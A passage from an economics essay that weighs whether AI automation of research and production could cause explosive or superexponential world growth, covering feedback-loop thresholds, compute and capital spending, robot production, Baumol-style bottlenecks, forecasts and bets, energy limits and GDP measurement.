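Production adds f_P because 1% more AI workers raise the labour available for production by f_P%. Output eventually rises by the same percentage, as people build machines and buildings to match. Improvements in general technology also lead to more investment, so if labour earns two-thirds of income, a 1% improvement eventually raises output by 1.5%.

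In a network with more complicated links, the equivalent test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which an improvement eventually grows with each pass through the network.

### Why 13% could be enough

Davidson and colleagues take their returns to research from Bloom and colleagues' work and from estimates of algorithmic progress in language models. The table uses returns to research from earlier sections and a labour share of two-thirds.

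| Sector | Return to research | Loop strength added if AI does 10% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.50 |
| Software research | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Production | not applicable | 0.10 |
| All other research | 1/3 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.77 |

At 13% automation the total reaches 1, which matches the published threshold. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from hardware research. According to the column, automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in final goods production. With the figures in the table, however, hardware counts five times as much as production and ten times as much as general research.

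Growth is also very sensitive to automation near the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points would make growth superexponential.

The threshold depends heavily on the return to hardware research. It would rise from 13% of all tasks to 27% if that return were 1 instead of 5, and to 33% if chips were no easier to improve than technology in general. Halving the return to software research would raise it only to 14%.

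The estimate of 5 comes from the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014. It is good evidence that chip research was unusually productive over that period, but AI needs fast memory and connections between thousands of chips as well as dense transistors. Transistors are also much closer to the size of atoms than they were in 1971, so the return could well be lower in future. Past progress required increasingly expensive factories too, and an AI that can do 13% of the research can't necessarily help to build them.

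The assumption that tasks have an elasticity of 1 matters at least as much. Under it, each doubling of the AI workforce raises output by the same percentage, even if people still do 87% of the tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 13% of tasks could raise output by at most about a third, however many AI workers there were. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still be superexponential if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In that case, no fixed share of automated tasks is sufficient.

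### A singularity within six years

In their most striking simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. They call the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

With the returns in the table, the loop strength in this case is about 1.5. Software research accounts for 1.2 of that, so the software loop would accelerate by itself. The other loops matter more if the return to software research is lower. They add about 0.3, which reduces the software return required for acceleration from 1 to about 0.7. At Tadepalli's lower estimate of 0.80, which counts computing for experiments, the software loop would fade out by itself but not with the other loops. At 0.45, the bottom of his range, it would fade out even with them.

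Davidson and colleagues also note that output could take many decades to diverge if the economy is only just past the threshold. For instance, if growth had doubled from 3% to 6% a year and the scale effect (B) were 0.2, the singularity would still be 83 years away.

### How long the hardware loop takes

Ord's objection to instant feedback applies more strongly to chips than to software, because every chip improvement must go through several slow physical steps before it adds to the AI workforce.

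Design is the easiest step for AI to speed up, since engineers do most of it on computers. Even so, Nvidia has launched a new generation of AI chips about every two years. Smaller or better transistors also require new manufacturing equipment, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Chipmakers then have to test each change on silicon wafers, which typically spend months in the factory. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and equip.

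AI chips also need memory. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, as an increasingly binding constraint. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of it, and they supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader category that includes high-bandwidth memory. If memory limits production, a better processor design won't increase the number of AI workers by much.

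Data centres are the quickest part to build. The largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

If each round of the hardware loop took two years, only three rounds could finish before the simulated singularity. AI might shorten some steps, particularly design and testing, but the early rounds would have to use today's factories and equipment. The hardware loop is therefore unlikely to contribute much to an acceleration that lasts only a few years, though it could matter a great deal to one that lasts decades.

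### How fast is computing growing?

The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year, according to Epoch AI figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. But Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies first bought Nvidia's H100 chip in large numbers. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to the same rate, with the stock doubling about every nine months.

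Growth in AI computing comes from both higher spending and cheaper computing, but only the second is evidence of progress in hardware. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing, and their capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year. If spending on AI chips has grown at a similar rate, each dollar must have bought roughly 45% more computing every year, and higher spending would account for more than half of the growth in new computing. This calculation is rough because capital spending also pays for land, buildings and ordinary servers, and AI's share of the total has been rising.

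The same decomposition works for electricity. Epoch AI reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record power capacity every ten months. Computing per watt must therefore have risen by about 40% a year at the largest sites, with the rest of the growth coming from increased power capacity.

Epoch AI puts the total electricity use of AI at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. If it is 30 gigawatts and doubles every ten months, then in a little under six years AI will need as much electricity as the whole world generates now. Data centres can avoid waiting for a slow grid for a while by installing their own gas turbines, but not at that scale.

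The cost of a large data centre suggests roughly what an AI workforce would require. Epoch AI estimates that an Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips, needs 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, or 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100 equivalent. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is also Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain. With software to match the brain, the site might support 700,000 AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed $15,000 per worker for the chips alone. At $50,000, their formula implies that society would have to reinvest well over a third of its output to grow by 30% a year.

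### Can spending keep outgrowing the economy?

The hyperscalers' capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which gives $777 billion for 2026. Estimates for 2026 vary with their date and with the companies' accounting years. In July, FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion for the year.

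These sums are still small compared with the economy. Juniewicz (2026) found in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that AI-related data centres, hardware and networking made up about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure made up about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022.

The table shows what happens if hyperscaler spending keeps growing by 70% a year. It assumes world output is about $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

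| Year | Spending at 70% annual growth | Share of world output | Vanguard's consensus figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.78 trillion | 0.6% | $0.78 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.2 trillion | 1.7% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $6.5 trillion | 4.4% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2032 | $19 trillion | 12% | |
| 2034 | $54 trillion | 31% | |

The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to railways. On this path, AI data centres would require more than all of this investment by 2034. Spending on them can therefore outgrow the economy for several more years, but not for decades. Like the rising share of workers in research, the rising share of output spent on AI can raise growth only temporarily. Once that share stops rising, spending on chips can grow only as fast as output.

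Money could become scarce well before then. According to Epoch AI, the five companies' capital spending was on course in June 2026 to overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before any investment, and theirs has been growing by about 23% a year. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, although its operating cash flow rose by 30%.

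The companies have turned to outside investors to cover the difference. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five are profitable, and all but Oracle hold large cash reserves. Epoch AI concluded in August, from a case study of Anthropic, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in computing. This seems right for the next year or two, since profitable companies can borrow a great deal. It is less clearly right for spending of several trillion dollars a year, because AI doesn't yet earn the revenue investors would need to justify it.

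The analysts behind Vanguard's figures expect spending to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion from 2027. If it did, and computing per dollar kept improving by 45% a year, new capacity would double about every 22 months instead of every nine months. But analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web.

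So far, very little of this spending is evidence of an output loop. Companies have mostly funded it with earnings from advertising, shopping and cloud computing, or with money from investors who expect AI to pay off later. Just to sustain spending of $1.2 trillion a year from its own earnings, AI would have to bring in at least that much after running costs, or about 0.8% of world output in 2030.

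### Investing ahead of demand

How much people should invest before AI has proved its worth is the central question in *GATE* (2025), an interactive model from Epoch AI. It simulates the output loop in four steps:

1. Society decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, in research on hardware and software, and in ordinary capital.
2. Investment increases effective compute.
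3. Developers use effective compute either to train larger AI systems, which can do more kinds of task, or to run more copies of existing systems, which do more work on the tasks AI can already perform.
4. Automation raises output, which increases what society can invest.

*GATE* includes several features that simpler models leave out. It assumes that building capital quickly costs more than building it slowly. Users can limit the energy available for computing or the efficiency that hardware can ever reach, and they can choose whether workers who lose their jobs to AI move to other tasks or leave the workforce.

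The model's investment decisions are less realistic. A single planner makes them all, aims for the highest possible consumption over time and, in the standard version, knows exactly how much computing full automation will require. Such a planner would build data centres long before they earned anything. Real companies don't know how much computing they will need and can't capture all the benefits of their research, so they would probably invest less. Users can add both complications, and the designers expect uncertainty to slow investment and automation.

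The model also makes automation too easy by leaving out limits on training data, and growth too slow by leaving out technological progress outside AI. It has no central forecast because its results depend on the settings, and it is most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. A fast result from the standard version shows what would be worth building if investors were certain that AI would succeed, so it is a poor guide to what they will actually fund.

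### How fast could automated industry double?

An automated economy would have to reproduce not only chips but also robots, factories, mines and power stations. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how long it would take to make a second copy of all of them.

He uses input-output tables, in which the American government records the equipment each of 402 industries owns and what it buys from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest such a system can grow if it reinvests all its output.

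Suppose a factory costs 1 unit of equipment to build, produces 1.5 units of equipment a year, and uses half the electricity from a power station that also costs 1 unit. Each factory then needs 1.5 units of capital in total, which equals its annual output, so an economy that reinvested everything once a year would double annually. If the power station cost 4 units instead, each factory would need 3 units of capital, and the economy would grow by 50% a year and take about 1.7 years to double. The growth rate therefore depends on the cost of the whole system, and making a small part of it cheaper hardly helps.

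Binder gets these results from the real tables:

| Case | Doubling time of physical output |
|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, no construction delays | About a year |
| With construction delays | Well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |
| Electricity generation, starting from today's economy | About four years, then another two |

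He attributes the difference from today's economy mainly to reinvestment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building factories faster would be pointless without workers to staff them, but an automated economy could also build robots to do that work. Robots would be a small part of the total cost, so even a tenfold increase in their price would barely slow growth.

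He also gives an example of the incentive to build them. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Including another $50,000 for an H100's worth of computing to run the AI that controls it, that would take about 16 weeks, still far better than most investments.

Binder holds technology constant, so once the economy in his model has adjusted, it grows at a constant rate, like the Y = A·K economy. The rate is well above 30% a year, but growth would accelerate only if technology also improved, which he thinks would happen within a few doublings. His growth rate is for physical output. GWP might grow much more slowly because the price of manufactured goods would collapse.

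His method is convincing about materials, since the tables record what industries use, and mining is only about 1% of output. It is less convincing about speed, because the tables describe an economy that was growing slowly, with suppliers, skills and construction crews in place for that pace. History suggests that rapid expansion might be harder. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that American production of fighter planes rose 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, up from 1.25-fold before. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but the industry took four years to build. But these were single products that could take workers and factories from the rest of the economy, and total American output never grew by as much as 20% a year during the war.

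Robot production also starts from a very low level.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |

Denain and Rivière point out that the doubling time for humanoid robots is a weak guide to the future because most buyers want them for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work in factories, has grown far more slowly.

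Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and manufacturers could expand production 10- to 30-fold if demand were strong.

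On these assumptions, they consider 1.5 million to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 construction workers and up to 120,000 staff. If each robot worked around the clock, 10 million of them would work as many hours as about 40 million people, or roughly 1% of the world's workforce.

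Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years. His forecast differs from Denain and Rivière's partly because he assumes AI can already do all human cognitive work, while they assume ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. They also leave out robots that build other robots, which they think would speed up production only after the first few waves. Until then, people would have to build the factories, and their speed would limit the output loop.

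## What could keep output from following AI capability?

AI could improve very quickly without making the world economy grow much faster. Much of GWP comes from things like haircuts, surgery and housing, which better software affects only indirectly. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson imagines a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and sells mathematical advice to the world. It wouldn't get rich, because the world buys very little of that advice. Hanson doubts that AI's rapid gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to most other jobs.

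### Why fast-improving sectors shrink

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' wages have risen anyway, because musicians would otherwise leave for industries that have become more productive. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and they take up a growing share of spending if people keep going to them. The reverse happened in farming, which employed about two-fifths of American workers in 1900. Farms now produce far more food but make up about 1% of GDP, so doubling their productivity again would barely affect total output.

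AI could have the same effect on whatever it automates. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI can produce and half on things that only people can produce, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If the automated half produces a times as much as before and the human half produces the same amount, then

total output = 1 / (½·(1/a) + ½)

| Output of the automated half | Total output | Automated half's share of spending |
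|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Unlimited productivity in half the economy only doubles total output. When the automated goods become ten times as plentiful, their relative price falls to a hundredth, so people spend a tenth as much on them relative to everything else. If all the displaced workers moved to the half still done by people and doubled its output, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, the limit would be four times the original total output.

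The growth rate of total output is an average of each sector's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose spending is split equally at first between an automated sector that grows by 50% a year and a human sector that grows by 1%. Total output then initially grows by about 26% a year. After ten years, the automated sector produces 58 times as much as at the start but receives only 2% of spending, so total growth has fallen to about 2%.

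This effect weakens one of Hanson's arguments. He would expect programmers' total pay to have risen if AI had made them much more productive, and he points out that it hasn't noticeably risen. But if demand for software grows less than its price falls, total pay should fall as programmers become more productive, so flat pay doesn't show that AI has had little effect.

In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), the Oxford economist Ian Goldin makes a similar calculation. He argues that AI could greatly help manufacturing, law and banking but not care, construction or hospitality. The first three make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would add 20% to output. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would add only 11% unless workers moved to other sectors. But Goldin may have counted too few sectors, since his own research group estimates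 that up to half of British and American jobs are vulnerable to automation.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes, so his argument doesn't depend on a slowdown in AI progress. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

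*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data to estimate how much weak links matter. In its model, machines and people can each do any given task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a person, so automation saves nothing at first. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people, by three percentage points a year or more in the paper's estimates. At three points, an automated task costs about half as much after 23 years as it would if people still did it.

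They also estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. Better machines for tasks already automated would have made little difference, because the tasks still done by humans would have limited output.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. Automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least fifty years. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. In both simulations, growth accelerates slowly and explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

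These dates are uncertain even if weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated in each year, a step they call a "heroic measurement", and they describe the results as preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. The speed of automation matters just as much in Bayesian Investor's criticism of Jones and Tonetti, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by then.

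The last tasks matter so much because output has a limit until machines can do every task, as in Aghion and colleagues' model. After that, growth depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines, as in the Y = A·K economy, and on whether technology improves.

Fast partial automation could still produce a burst of very rapid growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating about 50% to 70% of them.

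The first of these results is less surprising than it sounds. If the elasticity is 0.5 and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, automating 30% of tasks lets output rise to at most about twice its original level. Reaching that limit in four years would take growth of about 20% a year, and growth would then slow unless automation continued. So weak links are a good argument against a singularity while people still do essential work, but a much weaker one against a decade of very fast growth.

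### Could growth reach 10% within fifteen years?

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and that, in a textbook growth model, it can lead to an explosion in output.

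One suggested check on growth forecasts is to consider how rich people would be instead of how fast output would grow. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles output in 15 years, which would already be remarkable. Growth of 16.6% would multiply it by 10 in 15 years and by 100 in 30. This check is useful against careless forecasts, but it can't show that a tenfold increase is impossible, because it would have made the industrial revolution look implausible too.

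Their approach does help show how much automation fast growth would require. Growth of 10% a year for 15 years would multiply output by 4.2. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move, machines would have to take over slightly more than half of all tasks to achieve this. If other improvements in technology added 2% a year, machines would still have to take over more than two-fifths. These shares include physical work, so language models alone would not be enough.

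Anthropic's economic model produces similar results. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents the model and considers three possible paths for the American economy until 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme path, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. So Jones doesn't rule out such growth, despite his views on weak links. The disagreement is largely over how quickly AI could take on that much work throughout the economy.

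Moll has also bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if American GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. Moll should expect to profit at these odds as long as he thinks the probability is below 20%, so the bet is much weaker evidence of confidence than the words "extremely unlikely".

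Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth. The first is that automation is fast and spreads throughout the economy.

### Slow adoption and regulation

New technology often has little effect until firms reorganise around it. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but it took until around 1920 for electric motors to supply about half the power in American factories. Replacing a steam engine with one large motor saved little. The larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory. In Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon*, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu argues that firms are still working out how to redesign workflows and teams around AI, and that limits on robotics will slow automation in manufacturing and construction.

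One reply is that AI could reduce the need to reorganise. Unlike a motor, an AI system as capable as an experienced employee could learn a firm's procedures and help to change them. New firms could also organise themselves around AI and take customers from those that don't. Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers joining the economy, because it would fit only if AI could do whole jobs. An AI that does most of a job still needs people and procedures for the rest.

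In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that poor countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with rich ones. China averaged about 10% for three decades. This shows that people can build factories and change occupations much faster than they do in rich countries today. But China could adopt machines and business methods that already worked elsewhere, whereas firms at the frontier have to find out how to use AI by trial and error. No large country has sustained growth close to 30%.

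Governments can slow adoption even when firms are eager. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen contrasts fast sectors such as consumer electronics with slow ones such as health care, education and housing. According to the Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*, he blames government policies that restrict supply or subsidise demand in the slow sectors. The Baumol effect makes this worse, because health care alone is about 18% of American GDP and its share would rise if other things got cheaper.

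Erdil and Besiroglu do not consider regulation a decisive objection. Countries have a strong incentive to allow a technology that could make them much richer, and a few permissive countries might be enough to speed up world growth. Suppose countries with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%. After ten years, the fast-growing countries would produce about 35% of world output, and world output would be growing by more than 12% a year.

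Nuclear power is a reason for caution about this reply. Its share of world electricity has fallen from more than 17% in the 1990s to about 9%, partly because of regulation and public opposition, although any country that made it cheap would have gained an advantage. AI's potential gains are much larger, but it also threatens more jobs and poses greater risks that governments might want to control. Regulation seems more likely to delay explosive growth than prevent it, but a ten-year delay would be enough to make Moll and Imas right.

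### Demand for human-made services

Moll and Imas's second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on the things AI automates. They may not, for the reasons Baumol gave. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. Someone might prefer a human nurse or teacher even if a machine could do the job as well, so better AI can't remove this obstacle.

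Goldin adds that AI could increase the demand for care. If AI helps people live longer with chronic diseases but makes less progress against dementia, more workers will have to look after elderly people.

However, people may want some human-made services without wanting to spend most of their income on them. Suppose such services account for a fifth of spending today, machines do everything else and the elasticity is again 0.5. If every worker moved into these services, output could rise up to 25-fold. That is enough for more than a decade of growth at 30% a year, although growth would slow well before output reached the limit. Preferences could also change once machines were much cheaper and people had got used to them, as happened with recorded music.

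### Lost jobs, investment and accidents

The third assumption is that people can afford to buy the output and firms invest enough to produce it. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend, which could discourage firms from investing in the machines that would replace more workers. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

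Output still grows by 15% a year in that scenario, so job losses on this scale don't necessarily prevent fast growth. The money that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of machines, and demand falls short only if the owners neither spend it nor invest it. If they invest it in more chips, robots and power stations, output can grow while most people's consumption hardly rises. Governments could also tax the owners and pay the workers. But owners will invest only if they expect a profit, and a crash in AI companies' share prices, which Goldin expects, could interrupt investment for years.

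For now, companies are investing in AI on a very large scale. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from this investment that AI will raise productivity more than task-level estimates suggest. The investment counts against the idea that firms will be too cautious, but it reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

The fourth assumption is that AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value. Jones's weak links also imply that if every link is essential, an attacker can do great harm by breaking just one. His example is someone who uses an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

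A single incident would have to be enormous to stop fast growth. Losing 5% of output would set back an economy growing at 15% a year by less than five months. Repeated attacks would be more serious, as would government restrictions on AI imposed in response. Erdil and Besiroglu don't think the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend decisively rules out explosive growth. A catastrophe severe enough to end economic activity would rule it out.

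The final assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. AI research has limits, such as the need for computing to run experiments, and other fields have delays of their own. A drug company can't learn the ten-year effects of a treatment in a week. Benjamin Jones warns of "double bottlenecks", where some steps hold back research and others hold back the production that should benefit from it.

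Moll and Imas are right that the five assumptions together are demanding. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But they aren't independent, because AI that can do almost any job would make fast adoption, heavy spending on automated goods and automated research all more likely. The assumptions also don't have to hold completely, since slower research might still allow 10% growth if automation were fast enough. The case for slow growth is stronger for the next decade than for the next century, and Moll and Imas don't try to argue that growth will stay slow for a century.

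### Resources, energy and waste heat

Physical limits could hold back output however firms or governments behave. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, says that producing thirty times today's GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. GDP would reach that level in a century at 3.5% annual growth, or in 13 years at 30%.

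Roodman's depletion simulation shows how growth could cause a collapse by using up natural resources. Output in his model depends on several inputs multiplied together. More output normally leads to more of each input, but in this simulation it reduces natural resources, and depletes them faster as the economy accelerates. When an essential input approaches zero, output does too, and society can no longer replace the machines that wear out. Roodman shows that booms and collapses in his model happen in all the inputs at the same time, so an economy that runs out of resources loses its other wealth too.

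The table shows how quickly this could happen with a resource that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use, if use grew in proportion to output.

| Growth of output | Years until the resource runs out |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 3% a year | about 115 |
| Starting at 3% and accelerating with a B of 0.55 | 58 |
| 30% a year | 21 |

The singularity in the third case would come after 61 years, so the resource runs out about three years earlier. A larger stock would last longer, but no finite stock would last until the singularity.

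However, the collapse follows from the assumption that people can't use less of the resource or replace it. In reality, rising prices encourage them to do both. Most materials also remain on Earth after use, so people could recycle them with enough energy, which makes energy the more fundamental limit.

The world uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 240 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight. This heating is negligible now, but it would become significant if energy use kept growing as fast as output in an explosively growing economy.

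| Energy use (today = 1) | Waste heat per square metre | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 watts | 78 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 watts | 156 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 40 watts | 234 | 26 |

A hundredfold increase in energy use would have a similar effect to doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. This would be true even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. A thousandfold increase would probably warm the planet by more than 10°C.

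Solar power adds much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. But it needs land. Covering a tenth of all land with panels that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity would supply roughly 25 times as much energy as the world uses now. Output could also grow faster than energy use, as it already does, or industry could eventually move into space.

Physical limits rule out the singularity, which Roodman says "collides with the laws of physics". They also make it very hard to sustain growth of 30% a year on Earth for more than a few decades, but they don't prevent such growth from starting. An economy that used ten times as much energy as today's would be transformed, yet its waste heat would still be a small problem compared with greenhouse gases.

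### Could GDP miss a technological explosion?

Philip Trammell argues that real GDP, and therefore GWP, may be a poor measure of what AI does to the economy. He thinks that if we learned how much GDP would grow in each of two possible technological futures, we should often prefer the one with slower growth. He accepts that people in countries with higher GDP are usually better off, and that rising GDP usually means rising prosperity within a country, but it doesn't follow that we can use GDP to judge which future is better.

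Economists calculate real consumption growth by weighting the growth in each good's quantity by its share of spending. This works well if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget the same way at every income level. In that case, higher real consumption always means people are better off, and the order in which goods become more plentiful doesn't affect the result. But people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer.

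Trammell uses an economy that at first produces only food, and in which someone later invents string quartets. Suppose food production grows by 20% a year. Without quartets, real consumption also grows by 20% a year, even after people have more food than they can enjoy. Now suppose people can also hire quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year. Once food is plentiful, they might spend 90% of their income on music. Growth in real consumption would then be

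0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

People have as much food as before and music as well, so they are better off. But measured growth is much slower, because invention has given them something better to spend their money on.

The order in which goods become more plentiful can also affect how much real consumption grows. Suppose an economy has two goods, and the enjoyment from a quantity c of either is c/(1+c), which never exceeds 1. If both goods become 100 times as plentiful at the same pace, real consumption rises 100-fold. If the same increases happen one after the other, it rises about 158-fold, although people end up with the same quantities. By the time the second good increases, people have plenty of the first and spend most of their money on the second, so its growth counts for more.

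According to Trammell, other common complaints about GDP, such as its omission of housework, free goods and health, can be resolved in principle. This problem is harder because it comes from the way economists combine different goods into one number. He thinks self-replicating, general-purpose robots could make people enormously more prosperous without GDP exploding, or the reverse.

Moll and Imas also expect GDP to miss some of AI's benefits, which complicates the disagreement over their forecast. If robots doubled the supply of manufactured goods every year while people spent most of their income on human-made services, measured growth might stay below 5%. Moll would then win his bet even though industry was growing explosively. But slow GDP growth could also mean that AI had done little for the economy.

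Other measures can help to tell the two apart. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet that Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if either real GWP or the world's primary energy consumption rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak before 2043. Energy use would reveal an industrial boom hidden by falling prices. But it would miss most of the benefit of a cure for dementia, and it could rise just as fast if data centres used enormous amounts of power to produce little of value.

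## Is any acceleration visible yet, and what do forecasters expect?

World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. That is slightly below the 2010s average and far below the roughly 8% that Roodman's model implies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that American output grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 1.0%. Neither figure is unusual. American growth averaged 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, and computers arguably added about 0.65 points a year to TFP growth in the late 1990s.

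Output per hour of work has looked stronger, rising at an annual rate of more than 4% in the second and third quarters of 2025. But a 1% gain in one quarter is enough to produce a 4% annual rate, and output per hour can also rise because firms buy more equipment or lay off their least productive workers. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against an optimistic reading. It notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for American lawmakers, first included a productivity gain from AI in its projections in February 2026. The office's 2026 forecast still has TFP growing by only 0.8% a year from 2025 to 2029.

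### Building AI and using it

GDP includes a data centre in the year companies build it, whether or not anyone benefits from the AI it runs. Spending on AI can therefore raise growth before AI makes other firms more productive.

Some commentators credited AI spending with 39% to 92% of American growth in 2025. Economists at several large banks have since revised such figures down substantially, according to PeerLabs' *The AI-GDP measurement gap* (2026), because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $4 billion.

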